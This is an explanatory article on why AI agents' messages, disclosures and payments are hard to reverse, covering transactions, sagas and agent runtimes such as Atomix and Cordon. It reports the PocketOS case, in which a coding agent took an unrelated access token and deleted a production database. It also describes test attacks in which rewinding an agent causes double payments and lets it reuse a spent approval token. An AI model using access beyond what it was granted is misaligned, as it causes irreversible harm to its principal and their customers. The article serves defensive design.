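# Why AI Agents' Messages, Disclosures and Promises Are Hard to Undo

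## What counts as undoing an agent's action

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by calling tools, such as an email client, a browser or a database. The exact definition is still disputed, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, lists features that most definitions share. An agent plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

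Most current agents are built around a large language model, which by itself can only produce text. To act, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format that gives the name of a tool and the details it needs, for example "send email" with an address, a subject and a body. The software around the model carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next request. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, gives the example of a user who asks for failing tests to be fixed. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again.

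An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A counterparty is anyone outside the principal's control who receives, relies on or is affected by what the agent does. If a shop's agent orders stock, the shop is the principal and the supplier is a counterparty. The order is an outbound action, meaning any action that sends information, a request or a commitment beyond the principal's control, even if people wouldn't call it a message.

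How much an agent may do alone is a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, illustrates this by keeping an agent's model and tools fixed and changing only the user's role. The roles range from operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Other schemes set limits for individual actions. Each level in such a scheme, called an autonomy tier, specifies which actions the agent may take alone, which it must report and which need a person's approval. In one arrangement IMDA describes, the agent works freely until it reaches a critical step, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.

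Reversibility is a common basis for these tiers. IMDA lists it as a factor in how risky an agent's actions are, and recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible ones. In May 2026, the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued guidance telling organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency gains until security practices mature, as quoted by CyberScoop.

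The reasoning is about where to direct human attention. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits to a company's internal documents and gets one wrong. Checking an edit takes a minute, and reversing one takes five. Checking them all beforehand would take 100 minutes and save five, so the company does better to let the edits through and repair the bad one, provided that somebody notices it and the repair puts everything back. If the bad edit can't be repaired and loses the company a week's work, checking all 100 beforehand is well worth the time.

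Claude Code follows this division. It saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Its "accept edits" mode lets the agent change files without asking, while most other commands still need permission. Actions on databases, outside services and live deployments "can't be checkpointed", according to Anthropic's guide, so the user has to control those through permissions.

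### Three conditions for exact restoration

Restoration means returning everything affected to its earlier state, with nothing left over. It is a demanding standard. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for it:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The principal can write that state back unaided, using access it already has.
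3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The first condition fails more often than a user might expect. Claude Code can change a file with its editing tool or by running a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system. According to Anthropic's documentation of the rewind feature, the saved copies include edits made with the tool but not changes made by shell commands. By default, the program also deletes a session's copies about 30 days after it last saved one. So the same change may or may not be reversible, depending on how the agent made it and how long ago.

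A record is also of little use to someone who cannot act on it. An agent that cancels a hotel booking may leave a complete record of the booking, but only the hotel can reinstate it, and the hotel may have already given the room to someone else.

The third condition differs from the first two. A principal can check its backups and permissions before the agent acts, but it often cannot find out who has read a message or what they did next, and it cannot reverse either. An undo button copies a saved state over the current one, and it can do so only where the principal has write access, so it usually meets only the first two conditions. When the third also holds, as with a draft that nobody outside has opened, it holds because the change stayed private, not because of the button.

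Restoring a saved copy can destroy later work, even inside the principal's own systems. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent edits a text file, someone later edits a different paragraph, and a copy saved before the agent's edit then replaces the whole file. In all four versions of the file they tried, the original text came back and the later edit disappeared. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's change and kept the later work. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. The test files were few and synthetic, so the results don't show how common the problem is in real offices, but they do show that an undo can't be judged successful just because the file looks as it did before.

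### Restoration, compensation and deletion

Much of what people call undoing is either compensation or deletion, both of which are weaker. Compensation is a further action that makes up for an effect without erasing it, such as a refund or a correction. Deletion is weaker still, because it removes only the visible artefact, such as a post, an email or a table row, and can leave every consequence in place.

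| The agent's action | Deleting the artefact | Compensation | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites a private file | Removes the new text but does not bring back the old | Someone rewrites what was lost | Possible from a saved copy, if no outsider saw the change and the repair spares later work |
| Orders goods from a supplier | Clears the order from the principal's records, and the supplier still ships | The principal cancels and pays the supplier's costs | Possible only before the order reaches the supplier |
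| Publishes a post | Takes down the page, while readers keep what they learned and any copies | The principal publishes a correction | Possible only if no person or program outside has fetched the post |

The difference between restoration and compensation can be small. Waghmare and Sufi created a table in SQLite, a widely used database program, and then removed it. When an automatic numbering option was on, SQLite left behind an empty internal table. Strictly, that is not restoration, though hardly anyone would mind. Under their scheme, such a leftover is tolerable if it is bounded and the principal accepts it. That seems right for a stray table in the principal's own database, but much less clearly right when the leftover affects a counterparty, who has not been asked and may not find it acceptable.

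### A wrong price and a wrong attachment

Much of a routine business email's effect can remain after someone tries to undo it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action, and estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible.

A wholesaler uses an agent to answer price enquiries. A customer asks for 500 units of a product that sells at $21. The agent swaps the digits and emails a quote of $12 a unit, which makes the order $6,000 instead of $10,500. It also mistakenly attaches a spreadsheet of the prices other customers pay. The customer's purchasing software reads the quote as it arrives. An hour later, a sales manager at the wholesaler sees the mistake and deletes the email. Suppose the deletion even removes the customer's copy.

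The customer's buyer still knows what was in the email. If the buyer opened the spreadsheet, they also know what competitors pay and can use that in every later negotiation with this wholesaler and perhaps with others. The people whose prices it listed are counterparties too, although nobody wrote to them and they may never find out. This part of the damage is disclosure, which means making information available to someone who did not have it.

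The relationship between the two firms has also changed. The buyer has seen $12 in writing and may suspect that $21 leaves a good deal of room to negotiate. The buyer has also learned that this wholesaler lets confidential prices out, and can reasonably wonder who has been reading theirs. A prompt apology may ease that concern, but it also adds to what the buyer knows, and it will not restore the relationship to what it was the day before.

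Reliance is what a counterparty does, spends or forgoes because it believed the agent's statement. In that hour, the buyer may have turned down a rival's offer of $19 or promised a price to its own client. The law determines whether the wholesaler must honour the $12 price, but the rival's offer may have lapsed either way.

The purchasing software may have reacted to the email before any person did. Such software can record $12 as the wholesaler's current price, rank the wholesaler above its competitors or raise a purchase order. This is downstream automation, in which software, including other agents, acts on an agent's output without human review. The resulting records are in systems the wholesaler cannot edit and probably cannot see, and deleting the email does not change them.

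A corrected quote, or a discount offered in apology, would compensate for some of this, mainly the price and the customer's reliance on it, but would do very little about the spreadsheet. The deletion arguably made matters worse, because the wholesaler may have destroyed its most convenient record of what it told the customer.

### The PocketOS deletion

Compared with a mistyped price, the loss of a company's whole database seems irreversible. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, the Cursor editor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. After hitting a problem with a credential, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to send one command to Railway, the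 company's cloud provider, which deleted the storage volume that held the production database. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that this took nine seconds. The backups stored with the volume seemed to have been deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

The data was recovered after Crane published the post, so anyone who reads only the post will think it was lost. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's own account, reports that the customer was running again with all its data, and explains that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups even for customers who have set up none of their own. Railway is not a neutral source, but the customer agreed. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), from ABC News, reports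 that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, and that both Crane and Railway's chief executive said it took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

So the first condition was met, though PocketOS did not know it, but the second was not, because only Railway's staff could reach the copy. At the time, a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletion took effect at once. According to Abdelwahab, Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the programming interface too.

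The third condition also failed, and no backup could fix that. On the Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane describes a day spent helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were still paying through Stripe, the payment processor, but their accounts were missing from the old backup that PocketOS had put into service. The recovery presumably made that mismatch much easier to clear up, but it could not undo Saturday's disruption. A careless restore could also wipe out any later work the firms had entered in the stopgap database over the weekend.

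PocketOS's lost data still existed on a disk somewhere, so a person with the right access could copy it back. The wholesaler's problem is that other people now have a price and a spreadsheet they should not have, and restoring a backup would not take those away. The wholesaler's mistake is also likely to go unnoticed for longer. Crane was publicly appealing to Railway within ten minutes of finding the database gone, but the wrong quote looks like every other message in the day's sent mail. Unless a sales manager is watching closely, the first sign of trouble might be a purchase order for 500 units at $12.

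## How software holds back or compensates for outside effects

The wholesaler could most easily have stopped the $12 quote before it was sent. Once the quote reached the customer, the wholesaler could only respond to it. Database engineers worked on this problem decades before AI agents existed, and today's agent software takes most of its methods from them.

### Transactions and real actions

A transaction is a group of operations that a system treats as one. Moving $100 between bank accounts takes a debit and a credit, and a crash between the two would lose the money. So the system either completes both, and the transaction commits, or leaves neither in effect, and the transaction aborts. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traces the idea to contract law, in which a deal binds every party or none.

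To abort, a system needs a log. Each time it changes a record, it logs the old value and the new one. It can then work backwards through the log and restore the old values, much as Theseus followed his string back out of the Labyrinth, in Gray's comparison. This is called rollback. It restores the system's records but doesn't undo effects outside the system.

Gray called an action "real" if nobody can undo it, and his examples were operating a cash dispenser and moving an aeroplane's wings. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, he also mentioned drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile. Changes to database records are "protected", which means the system can undo them and must do so if the transaction aborts. Gray counted ordinary messages as protected too. That makes sense for messages between parts of one system, because the system can withdraw them along with everything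 else. But an email to a customer is a real action, because it has left the system.

Gray's rule was to delay real actions until the transaction commits. While the transaction is running, the system only records the actions it will have to take and gives each one a number. It carries them out after the commit. If a crash interrupts this stage, the system can start again and use the numbers to skip the actions it has already completed. Most of the agent software described here relies on some version of delaying actions, numbering them or both.

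Even protected changes should stay hidden until their transaction commits. If a second transaction reads the unfinished work, acts on it and commits, the first can no longer abort cleanly. Restoring the earlier state fails for much the same reason when an outsider has acted on an agent's change.

### The output commit problem

Long-running programs, such as scientific simulations, save their state from time to time in a checkpoint and restart from it after a crash. Recovery is harder when programs exchange messages. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, describes a sender that restarts from a checkpoint older than its last message. The receiver then has a message that the sender has no record of sending. To make the two agree, the receiver has to roll back as well, and so does any program it sent messages to in the meantime.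 In the worst case, every program restarts from the beginning.

That takes a lot of resources but is possible while one operator controls all the programs. But a printer cannot erase a character it has printed. A supplier will not rewind its order system because a customer's agent crashed, let alone persuade its own suppliers to rewind theirs.

A system must not send a message to the outside until it can guarantee that it will never roll back to a point before the send. This is called the output commit problem. The system can provide that guarantee by saving a checkpoint just before it sends, or by logging every unpredictable event, such as each incoming message, so that after a crash it can replay the run exactly and reach the same point. Both methods delay the message.

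An agent's commit point is the moment after which its own system can no longer stop an effect from reaching the outside. The recovery window is the time when someone can still stop the effect, restore the earlier state or compensate for it easily. This window may extend past the commit point, as when a hotel allows free cancellation until Friday. Stopping a message before the commit point is usually easiest, because nobody outside has seen it.

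The guarantee covers only crashes, though, so the wholesaler's software could have solved the output commit problem and still sent the customer the mistaken price of $12.

### Sagas

Delaying real actions works well when a transaction lasts a second or two. Gray's own counterexample was a travel agency, whose work for one customer can last weeks. Each booking is a finished transaction with an airline or a hotel, so the agency can't abort it and has to cancel it with a second transaction. A database that kept the relevant records locked for weeks would also make other users wait.

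Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such work into a sequence of short transactions, each of which commits by itself. For each step, the developer also writes a compensating transaction. The system then guarantees that either every step completes or the compensating transactions make up for the ones that did. Suppose an agent is booking a trip:

1. It books a flight for $400.
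2. It books a hotel for $300.
3. It tries to book a car, but the hire company has none left.
4. It cancels the hotel, which keeps $50.
5. It cancels the flight, and the airline keeps $80.

The cancellations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. For example, if the hotel gave a discount to the airline's passengers, cancelling the flight first could invalidate the hotel booking before the agent cancelled it.

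At the end, all the records are consistent, but the customer has paid $130 for no trip. The saga has compensated for its earlier steps without restoring the original situation. The hotel may also have turned another guest away while the agent held the room. This can happen because a saga commits each step before the whole job is done, so outsiders can see and act on steps that the system later reverses.

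Sagas also need a compensating action that works. Where none exists, Gray suggested that the software might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". If the software has emailed the customer's colleagues her arrival time, it can partly compensate by sending a second email saying that she isn't coming, but some of them may have rearranged their week by then.

### Atomix: holding messages until a task settles

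An agent runtime is the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes one that combines sagas with Gray's rule about waiting. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter of about 17 lines that specifies what the tool affects and how Atomix should treat it.

Atomix immediately runs calls that the adapter labels reversible, such as database changes and refundable bookings. It buffers some local changes, such as file writes, until the end. It also holds emails, money transfers and physical actions. The agent receives a notice that its email is queued, then carries on working.

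In the trip example, the agent gets real confirmations from the airline, the hotel and the car company, while the email to the customer waits. Before releasing it, Atomix goes through these steps:

1. The program that coordinates the agents declares the task's list of actions closed.
2. Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same bookings, by another agent for instance, is still unfinished.
3. It checks that nothing the agent read has changed since.
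4. It runs any further check that the developer has added.

If every check passes, Atomix sends the email and accepts the bookings as final. If a check or the task itself fails, it discards the email and cancels the bookings in reverse order.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this by making tasks fail in five different ways, with 100 trials of each. In every trial, the correct result was to send no email. They ran the same trials with a saga, with a method that restores a checkpoint and tries again, with no protection, and with a version of Atomix in which the email tool was mislabeled.

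| Why the task failed | No protection | Saga | Checkpoint and retry | Atomix | Atomix with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool failed | Sent | Sent | Sent | Held | Held |
| The agent was trying several plans and chose another | Sent | Sent | Held | Held | Sent |
| Information the agent had read was out of date | Sent | Sent | Held | Held | Sent |
| A final check rejected the task | Sent | Held | Held | Held | Held |
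| A call timed out | Sent | Sent | Sent | Held | Sent |
| Wrong emails sent, out of 500 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 0 | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails it was supposed to. Within each row, a method sent either all of the wrong emails or none, so the saga's 400 out of 500 shows which failures let an email out but doesn't measure how often that would happen in an office. Two older techniques also sent no wrong emails, after the researchers had written special handling for the email tool. Atomix's advantage over them is that it needs less code per tool, 17 lines rather than 30 to 50.

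The last column shows how much depends on the label. Atomix applies whatever label it has, so if the adapter mislabels an email, Atomix doesn't hold it back. In a separate test, wrong labels let out 17 irreversible actions in 200 trials. A missing compensation handler led to 35, but in that case Atomix did raise an alert.

Researchers also disagree about the right label. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, while Atomix's taxonomy classes it as irreversible. Under the first label, a saga could reasonably send the email at once and correct it later if necessary. Zhai and colleagues also prove that once a compensable action conflicts with a user's new instructions, no planning method can avoid the extra work of compensating for it. The proof follows almost immediately from their definitions, but they draw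 sound practical advice from it, which is to reduce that work by changing the tools, for instance by adding a cancellation function or moving irreversible steps to the end.

Even with perfect labels, Atomix's basic checks cover only how the task ran; they don't check whether the message is right. When the researchers gave it 22 actions with invalid content, it committed all of them, but it committed none after they added a suitable check at the last step. Without such a check, Atomix would have sent the wholesaler's quote, because nothing in that task failed.

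Holding a message back works better when the agent can continue without a reply. A confirmation email can wait until the end of a booking, but an agent negotiating a price needs the supplier's answer before it can write its next message. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend treating one phase of action, rather than a whole long workflow, as a transaction. In a negotiation, each message would then have its own commit point, so if the fourth round failed, the software could not recall an offer sent in the first. When a task ends with two emails, Atomix sends them one after the other. If the first is sent and the second permanently fails, Atomix can only report which one was sent.

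### SagaLLM and Cordon: checking the whole task

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents that plan together. It adds independent validation of the agents' work and preserves context that the models might otherwise lose. Validation can stop a bad plan before an agent acts on it, but once an agent has acted, SagaLLM relies on compensation. In their comparison of such systems, Mohammadi and colleagues credit SagaLLM with checking content and catching outdated plans, but not with sorting actions by type or holding back irreversible ones. Because it doesn't hold actions back, it can't release one by mistake because of a wrong label, but a step without a good compensating action is still a problem.

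*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines a check on the whole task with a hold on outside effects. Its example is an agent that investigates a system failure. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and drafts a message for the on-call team's Slack channel. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but part of the key may have passed from the logs through the summary into the message.

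Cordon stores the agent's file changes in a separate copy, which looks to the agent like the real workspace, and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce later ones, so that it can trace the Slack message back to the logs. When the task is ready, Cordon checks the file changes, the outbox and these records together against the user's current request, the agent's permissions and the organisation's rules. It may also ask a person to approve a particular action. If the task passes, Cordon copies the file changes into the real workspace and releases the actions in the outbox. If not, it discards the copy and cancels the waiting actions.

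Chen and colleagues tried this on 45 workflows, each containing a risky action. An agent with no such protection carried out the action in all 45, while Cordon stopped it in all 45. They also tested nine kinds of existing defence, such as output filters and sandboxes, each alone and on just five of the workflows. In total, these defences stopped 14 of the actions beforehand, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. A company that ran several of them at once might do better. Chen and colleagues built the workflows themselves, around risks that Cordon's rules cover.

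Cordon's protection did not seem to interfere with ordinary work. On one standard set of harmless tasks, the agent scored 90% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On another, it scored 100% both with and without Cordon.

Cordon depends on tool descriptions as much as Atomix does. Each tool has to declare what it reads, what it changes, what it sends out and when it needs approval. If a plugin can't declare its effects, Cordon either refuses to run it or records that the action was outside its control. Refusing is safer, but a company that relies on many such plugins may be tempted to let them run and only record their actions.

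In the wholesaler's case, Cordon could plausibly have caught the spreadsheet if a rule had marked other customers' prices as confidential, because the link between that file and an outgoing email would have broken the rule. The swapped digits would have been harder to catch, because a price of $12 breaks no rule about secrets or permissions. Someone would have had to add a rule that compares each quote with the price list.

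### How restoring an agent can send a message twice

Agents use checkpoints as well. A framework, the toolkit a developer builds an agent with, may restart the agent from a checkpoint after a crash, and a user may rewind it to try a different approach. Either way, only the agent's own state goes back. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of an agent that has to pay Bob $500:

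1. The framework saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up a random reference number and asks the bank to transfer $500. The bank does so.
3. The agent crashes.
4. The framework restores the checkpoint, in which the transfer hasn't happened yet.
5. The agent asks for the transfer again, and Bob receives another $500.

Banks and payment companies normally use Gray's numbering to guard against duplicate payments. If two requests arrive with the same reference number, the bank carries out only one. An ordinary program can send the same number again when it retries a request. A language model instead rewrites the request and makes up a new number, so the bank treats the two requests as separate payments. Setting the model to its most predictable mode doesn't reliably help, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

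Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, using the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank. All 10 trials with a restored checkpoint produced a double payment, and none of the 10 without one did. The numbers are small, but the result is easy to believe because a random reference will almost never repeat. A dishonest payee could exploit this by running a service that crashes the agent after each payment.

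Rewinding an agent can also restore a permission it has already used. In another of their tests, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, an employee rewinds the agent to the moment when it still had the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion went through both times they tried it when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but the server refused every attempt when it kept a list of used tokens.

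Duplicates can also arise without a language model. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five agent frameworks with fixed scripts in place of a model. After a forced crash, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded as done, and CrewAI repeated completed actions despite a promise in its documentation to resume "without re-running completed work". Khan also had several processes resume the same paused run at once, as might happen if two servers both picked up a manager's approval. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action, so a single approval could send the same email several times. When an optional fix required each process to claim the approval in a shared record before acting, only one process acted.

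Users have reported repeated or leftover tool effects in all 12 agent frameworks that Zheng and colleagues examined, including emails that CrewAI resent. These reports don't show how often such effects occur.

ACRFence, a proposed remedy, lets the first call go through as usual and records it if it is irreversible. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the record. If the two mean the same thing, ACRFence returns the old response without repeating the action. If they differ, for example because the recipient has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. It also warns the agent before it reuses a spent token.

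Zheng and colleagues have tested the attacks but have not yet built the defence. It would depend on judging which calls are irreversible and which mean the same thing, and the second judgement could be difficult. Suppose the principal owes Bob a second $500. If the comparing model mistakes the new payment for a repeat, the agent gets the old receipt and Bob doesn't get the second payment. Payments at least have an amount and a recipient to compare, but two differently worded emails to the same customer could be a duplicate, a correction or a new offer.

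Whichever method a developer chooses, software can still crash after sending a message but before recording that it did. When it restarts, it may have no record of whether the message went out. If it sends again, the customer may get two copies, and if it doesn't, the customer may get none. Cordon resends only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed, and otherwise leaves the case for audit or compensation. That caution is surely right for a payment, but for a meeting reminder, two copies would do less harm than none.

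### How much agent research covers rollback

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one session to the next. Only 27 of them, about 6%, provide any rollback mechanism. None reports how often recovery succeeds after an agent's stored information is corrupted, or what resources recovery requires.

The 6% is a share of the collected work, not of agent products. The collection includes benchmarks, other surveys and older work on human memory, much of which had no reason to offer undo. But the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback and related controls, so their collection is unlikely to make such work look rarer than it is.

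The 27 also mix three abilities: reverting an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues say the last is even rarer. A product that advertises rollback may therefore offer only the first, which cannot undo a sent email.

### What a delay buys

Atomix and Cordon release a message as soon as their checks pass. A simpler method is to hold every message for a fixed time, as email programs do with "undo send", so that someone can catch mistakes the software misses. How much this helps depends on how quickly people notice errors.

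Suppose an agent writes 1,000 messages and 20 of them are wrong. Staff take 30 minutes on average to notice an error, and the times follow an exponential distribution, so an unnoticed error is just as likely to be noticed in the next minute however long it has been waiting. The chance that someone notices an error within *h* minutes is then 1 − e^(−*h*/30). On average, a hold of *h* minutes stops 20 × (1 − e^(−*h*/30)) wrong messages. For a 30-second hold, that is 20 × (1 − e^(−1/60)), or about 0.3.

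| Length of hold | Wrong messages stopped, out of 20 | Total delay to the 980 correct messages |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.3 | 8 hours |
| 5 minutes | 3.1 | 82 hours |
| 30 minutes | 12.6 | 490 hours |
| 2 hours | 19.6 | 1,960 hours |

A 30-second hold helps when the author of a message notices a mistake right after pressing "send". An agent's messages often have no author who would do this, and at this rate of noticing, the hold would stop about one wrong message in 60. A two-hour hold would stop nearly all of them, but the later minutes stop fewer errors than the earlier ones. Going from 30 minutes to two hours stops seven more wrong messages and delays the correct ones by a total of 1,470 more hours, or 210 hours for each extra error stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the messages. Few people mind if a newsletter goes out two hours late, but a customer waiting that long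 for a login code will have given up.

A hold stops errors only if someone checks the messages while they wait. If nobody does, a two-hour hold just delivers the same 20 errors two hours later. This also happens if the hold runs from 2 to 4 a.m. and the office opens at 9.

The 30-minute average also has to be for errors that staff can find without hearing from the recipient. Companies often learn of a mistake when the recipient asks about it, which can't happen until the message arrives. If half of the 20 errors would come to light only in that way, the two-hour hold stops 9.8 errors instead of 19.6, and it delays the recipients' reports by two hours.

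The wholesaler's sales manager spotted the wrong quote after an hour. With a 30-minute hold, the quote would already have gone out. A two-hour hold would have kept both the price and the spreadsheet inside the company, if the manager was checking the outbox and not just the sent mail. But every other customer who asked for a price that day would also have waited two hours, and the rival with the $19 offer might well have answered first.

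## Why disclosed information cannot be taken back

When the wholesaler's spreadsheet reached the customer, copies of it ended up on machines the wholesaler didn't control. Someone who knows where those copies are and has the power to erase them can do so. But even if every copy is deleted, a customer who has read the spreadsheet still knows what its competitors pay.

### Where the copies go

A business email usually passes through the sender's and the recipient's mail servers, and either may keep a log or an archive. The recipient's phone and laptop also download copies. If the recipient's company backs up its mailboxes every night, deleting the email the next morning doesn't remove it from the backup. Colleagues forward the message, sometimes through a forgotten automatic rule. Browsers keep temporary copies of web pages, called caches, and search engines and web archives collect their own.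 An agent can also leave information in another company's logs without sending a message, for example by typing it into a search.

The sender knows about few of these copies and may miss one even on the site where the deletion took place. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports that four researchers drew on the edit history of a little-used wiki to rebuild deleted pages that AI agents had written there. They then published the pages on a new site.

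The law prevents some recipients from deleting information they receive. US securities brokers must keep their business communications for at least three years, and a company involved in a lawsuit must preserve documents relevant to it.

A deletion request also has to identify what the recipient should delete, which can mean disclosing it again. *Privacy incident exposes risks in screen-capable agents*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes a user's request that the company erase private material an agent had captured from the screen. According to the user, whose account nobody seems to have verified, a support agent asked for a screenshot of the material with only the sensitive part blurred. The user refused and instead sent exact times and cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. OpenAI could use a hash to find the matching image without seeing it again.

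With many recipients, complete deletion becomes unlikely even if nearly everyone cooperates. Suppose an agent sends a confidential file to 40 people and the principal asks them all to delete it. Each has a 3% chance of keeping a copy, perhaps in a forgotten backup. If those chances are independent, the chance that no copy remains is 0.97^40, or about 30%.

| Recipients | Each has a 1% chance of keeping a copy | 3% | 10% |
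|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 65% |
| 40 | 33% | 70% | 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

If 40 recipients act independently, the chance that at least one keeps a copy is below 5% only if each has less than about a 1 in 780 chance of keeping one.

The 3% is only an assumption, and the chances that different copies survive are often linked. If all 40 people work for one company, and copies survive only if the company's mail archive keeps them, the chance that any copy survives is just 3%, but if one survives, all 40 do. If the 40 people work for unrelated companies, the chance is closer to 70%. The calculation covers only copies, and all 40 people may have read the file before they deleted it.

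### Training data

Putting a message into an AI tool can create a copy that is especially hard for the sender to remove. According to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026), most major chatbots use consumers' conversations for training by default. If a customer pastes the wholesaler's email into a chatbot to ask what it means, the email may end up in a training set.

Training adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside a model, called weights, so that the model predicts its training text better. Deleting the email from the training set doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. Most emails probably leave no recognisable trace, but models sometimes reproduce rare passages word for word. The provider could train a new model without the email, which is very expensive, or filter the old model's answers, which hides the information but leaves it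 in the weights.

Agents widen this route because they can read a whole inbox, including what other people have sent to it. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, reported in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several technology companies had planned to train models on data that agents extracted from private messages. The companies have since committed not to. The regulator also pointed out that people who write to someone with such an agent probably don't know that it is reading their messages. If so, they won't know to ask for any copies to be deleted.

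### Combining releases

People can also combine messages to learn something that none of them contained. Suppose a company's agent tells a journalist in March that the ten people in the design team earn $60,000 on average. In April, after one of them has left, it tells another journalist that the remaining nine earn $58,000 on average. Anyone with both figures can work out that the ten earned $600,000 in total and the nine earn $522,000, so the person who left earned $78,000, assuming that nobody else's pay changed.

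Neither answer disclosed a salary by itself, so a reviewer who saw only one would probably have approved it. Even a check on a whole task, such as Cordon's, would miss the problem if the two answers belonged to different tasks a month apart. There is also no obvious thing to delete. If the company withdrew the April figure, anyone who had already done the subtraction would still know the salary, and the March figure could still be combined with whatever the company releases next.

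When an agent sends a message, it is hard to judge how sensitive the message is, because its sensitivity depends partly on what the recipient already knows or will find out later.

### Making leaked information useless

A principal who can't retrieve information can sometimes stop people from using it. If an agent emails a password to a stranger, the principal can change the password. The stranger still knows the old one, but it no longer gives access to the system. This works because the password was useful only for getting into that system, and the principal controls what the system accepts.

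A diagnosis, by contrast, can't be replaced after it is disclosed. If an agent sends a patient's HIV test result to the patient's employer, the employer can treat the patient differently without having access to any system. A law may forbid that, but the patient would have to prove it happened.

| What leaked | How someone can block its use | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A password or access token | The principal changes it | Anything an intruder copied or damaged before the change |
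| A payment card number | The bank cancels the card | Earlier fraudulent charges, which the bank may refund |
| A product's launch date | The principal moves the launch, at some cost | Rivals know that the product is coming |
| A negotiating limit | Nobody can during the negotiation, unless the principal's position really changes | The other side can hold out for the limit |
| A diagnosis | Nobody can, though the law may forbid some uses | Everyone who has read it knows it |

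Agents increasingly negotiate, and a negotiating limit is hard to take back once disclosed. Suppose a company will pay up to $50,000 a year for an office and expects to settle at around $44,000. Its agent accidentally forwards the landlord an internal note that states the limit. The company can announce that its limit is now $45,000, but the landlord has no reason to believe this and may insist on $50,000. The mistake could therefore cost the company $6,000 a year for the length of the lease. If the company looks for an office elsewhere, the first landlord can no longer use the limit, but the company loses that office.

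Blocking also has a recovery window, which can be very short. PocketOS's agent deleted the database with a single command, so changing the access token afterwards would have been too late. Software can try a leaked password within seconds, whereas a landlord may take days to reply. The principal's speed therefore matters most when a password leaks. A fast response helps much less once someone has read a diagnosis, so nearly all the protection has to come before the agent sends anything.

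### Expiring links and revoked access

An agent can send a link to a file instead of the file itself. The file stays on the principal's server, which checks each request and refuses it if the link has expired or the principal has revoked access. An attachment's commit point comes when the email leaves, but a link delays the commit point for the file's contents until somebody outside opens the file, so the principal has more time to notice a mistake.

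The server can also log every request. If the log shows that nobody fetched the file before the principal revoked access, then no outsider has its contents, and the principal has undone the disclosure except for whatever the covering email revealed. If the agent had sent the 40 recipients a link and only 10 had opened it, the same 3% assumption would give a 26% chance of a surviving copy instead of 70%, because the other 30 would never have seen the file.

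A request in such a log doesn't always mean that a person has read the file, because chat programs open links automatically to show a preview and security software opens them to check for viruses. Even then, the program may have kept a copy. If the link works for anyone who has it, the log may not show who opened it either, since a recipient could have passed it on. Requiring people to sign in solves most of these problems but annoys some customers.

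Revoking a link doesn't delete copies of the file that people have already downloaded, or screenshots of it. A seven-day expiry also does little if most recipients open their mail within the hour. It mainly protects against people who find the link later, such as an intruder who breaks into an old mailbox.

### The ChatGPT images

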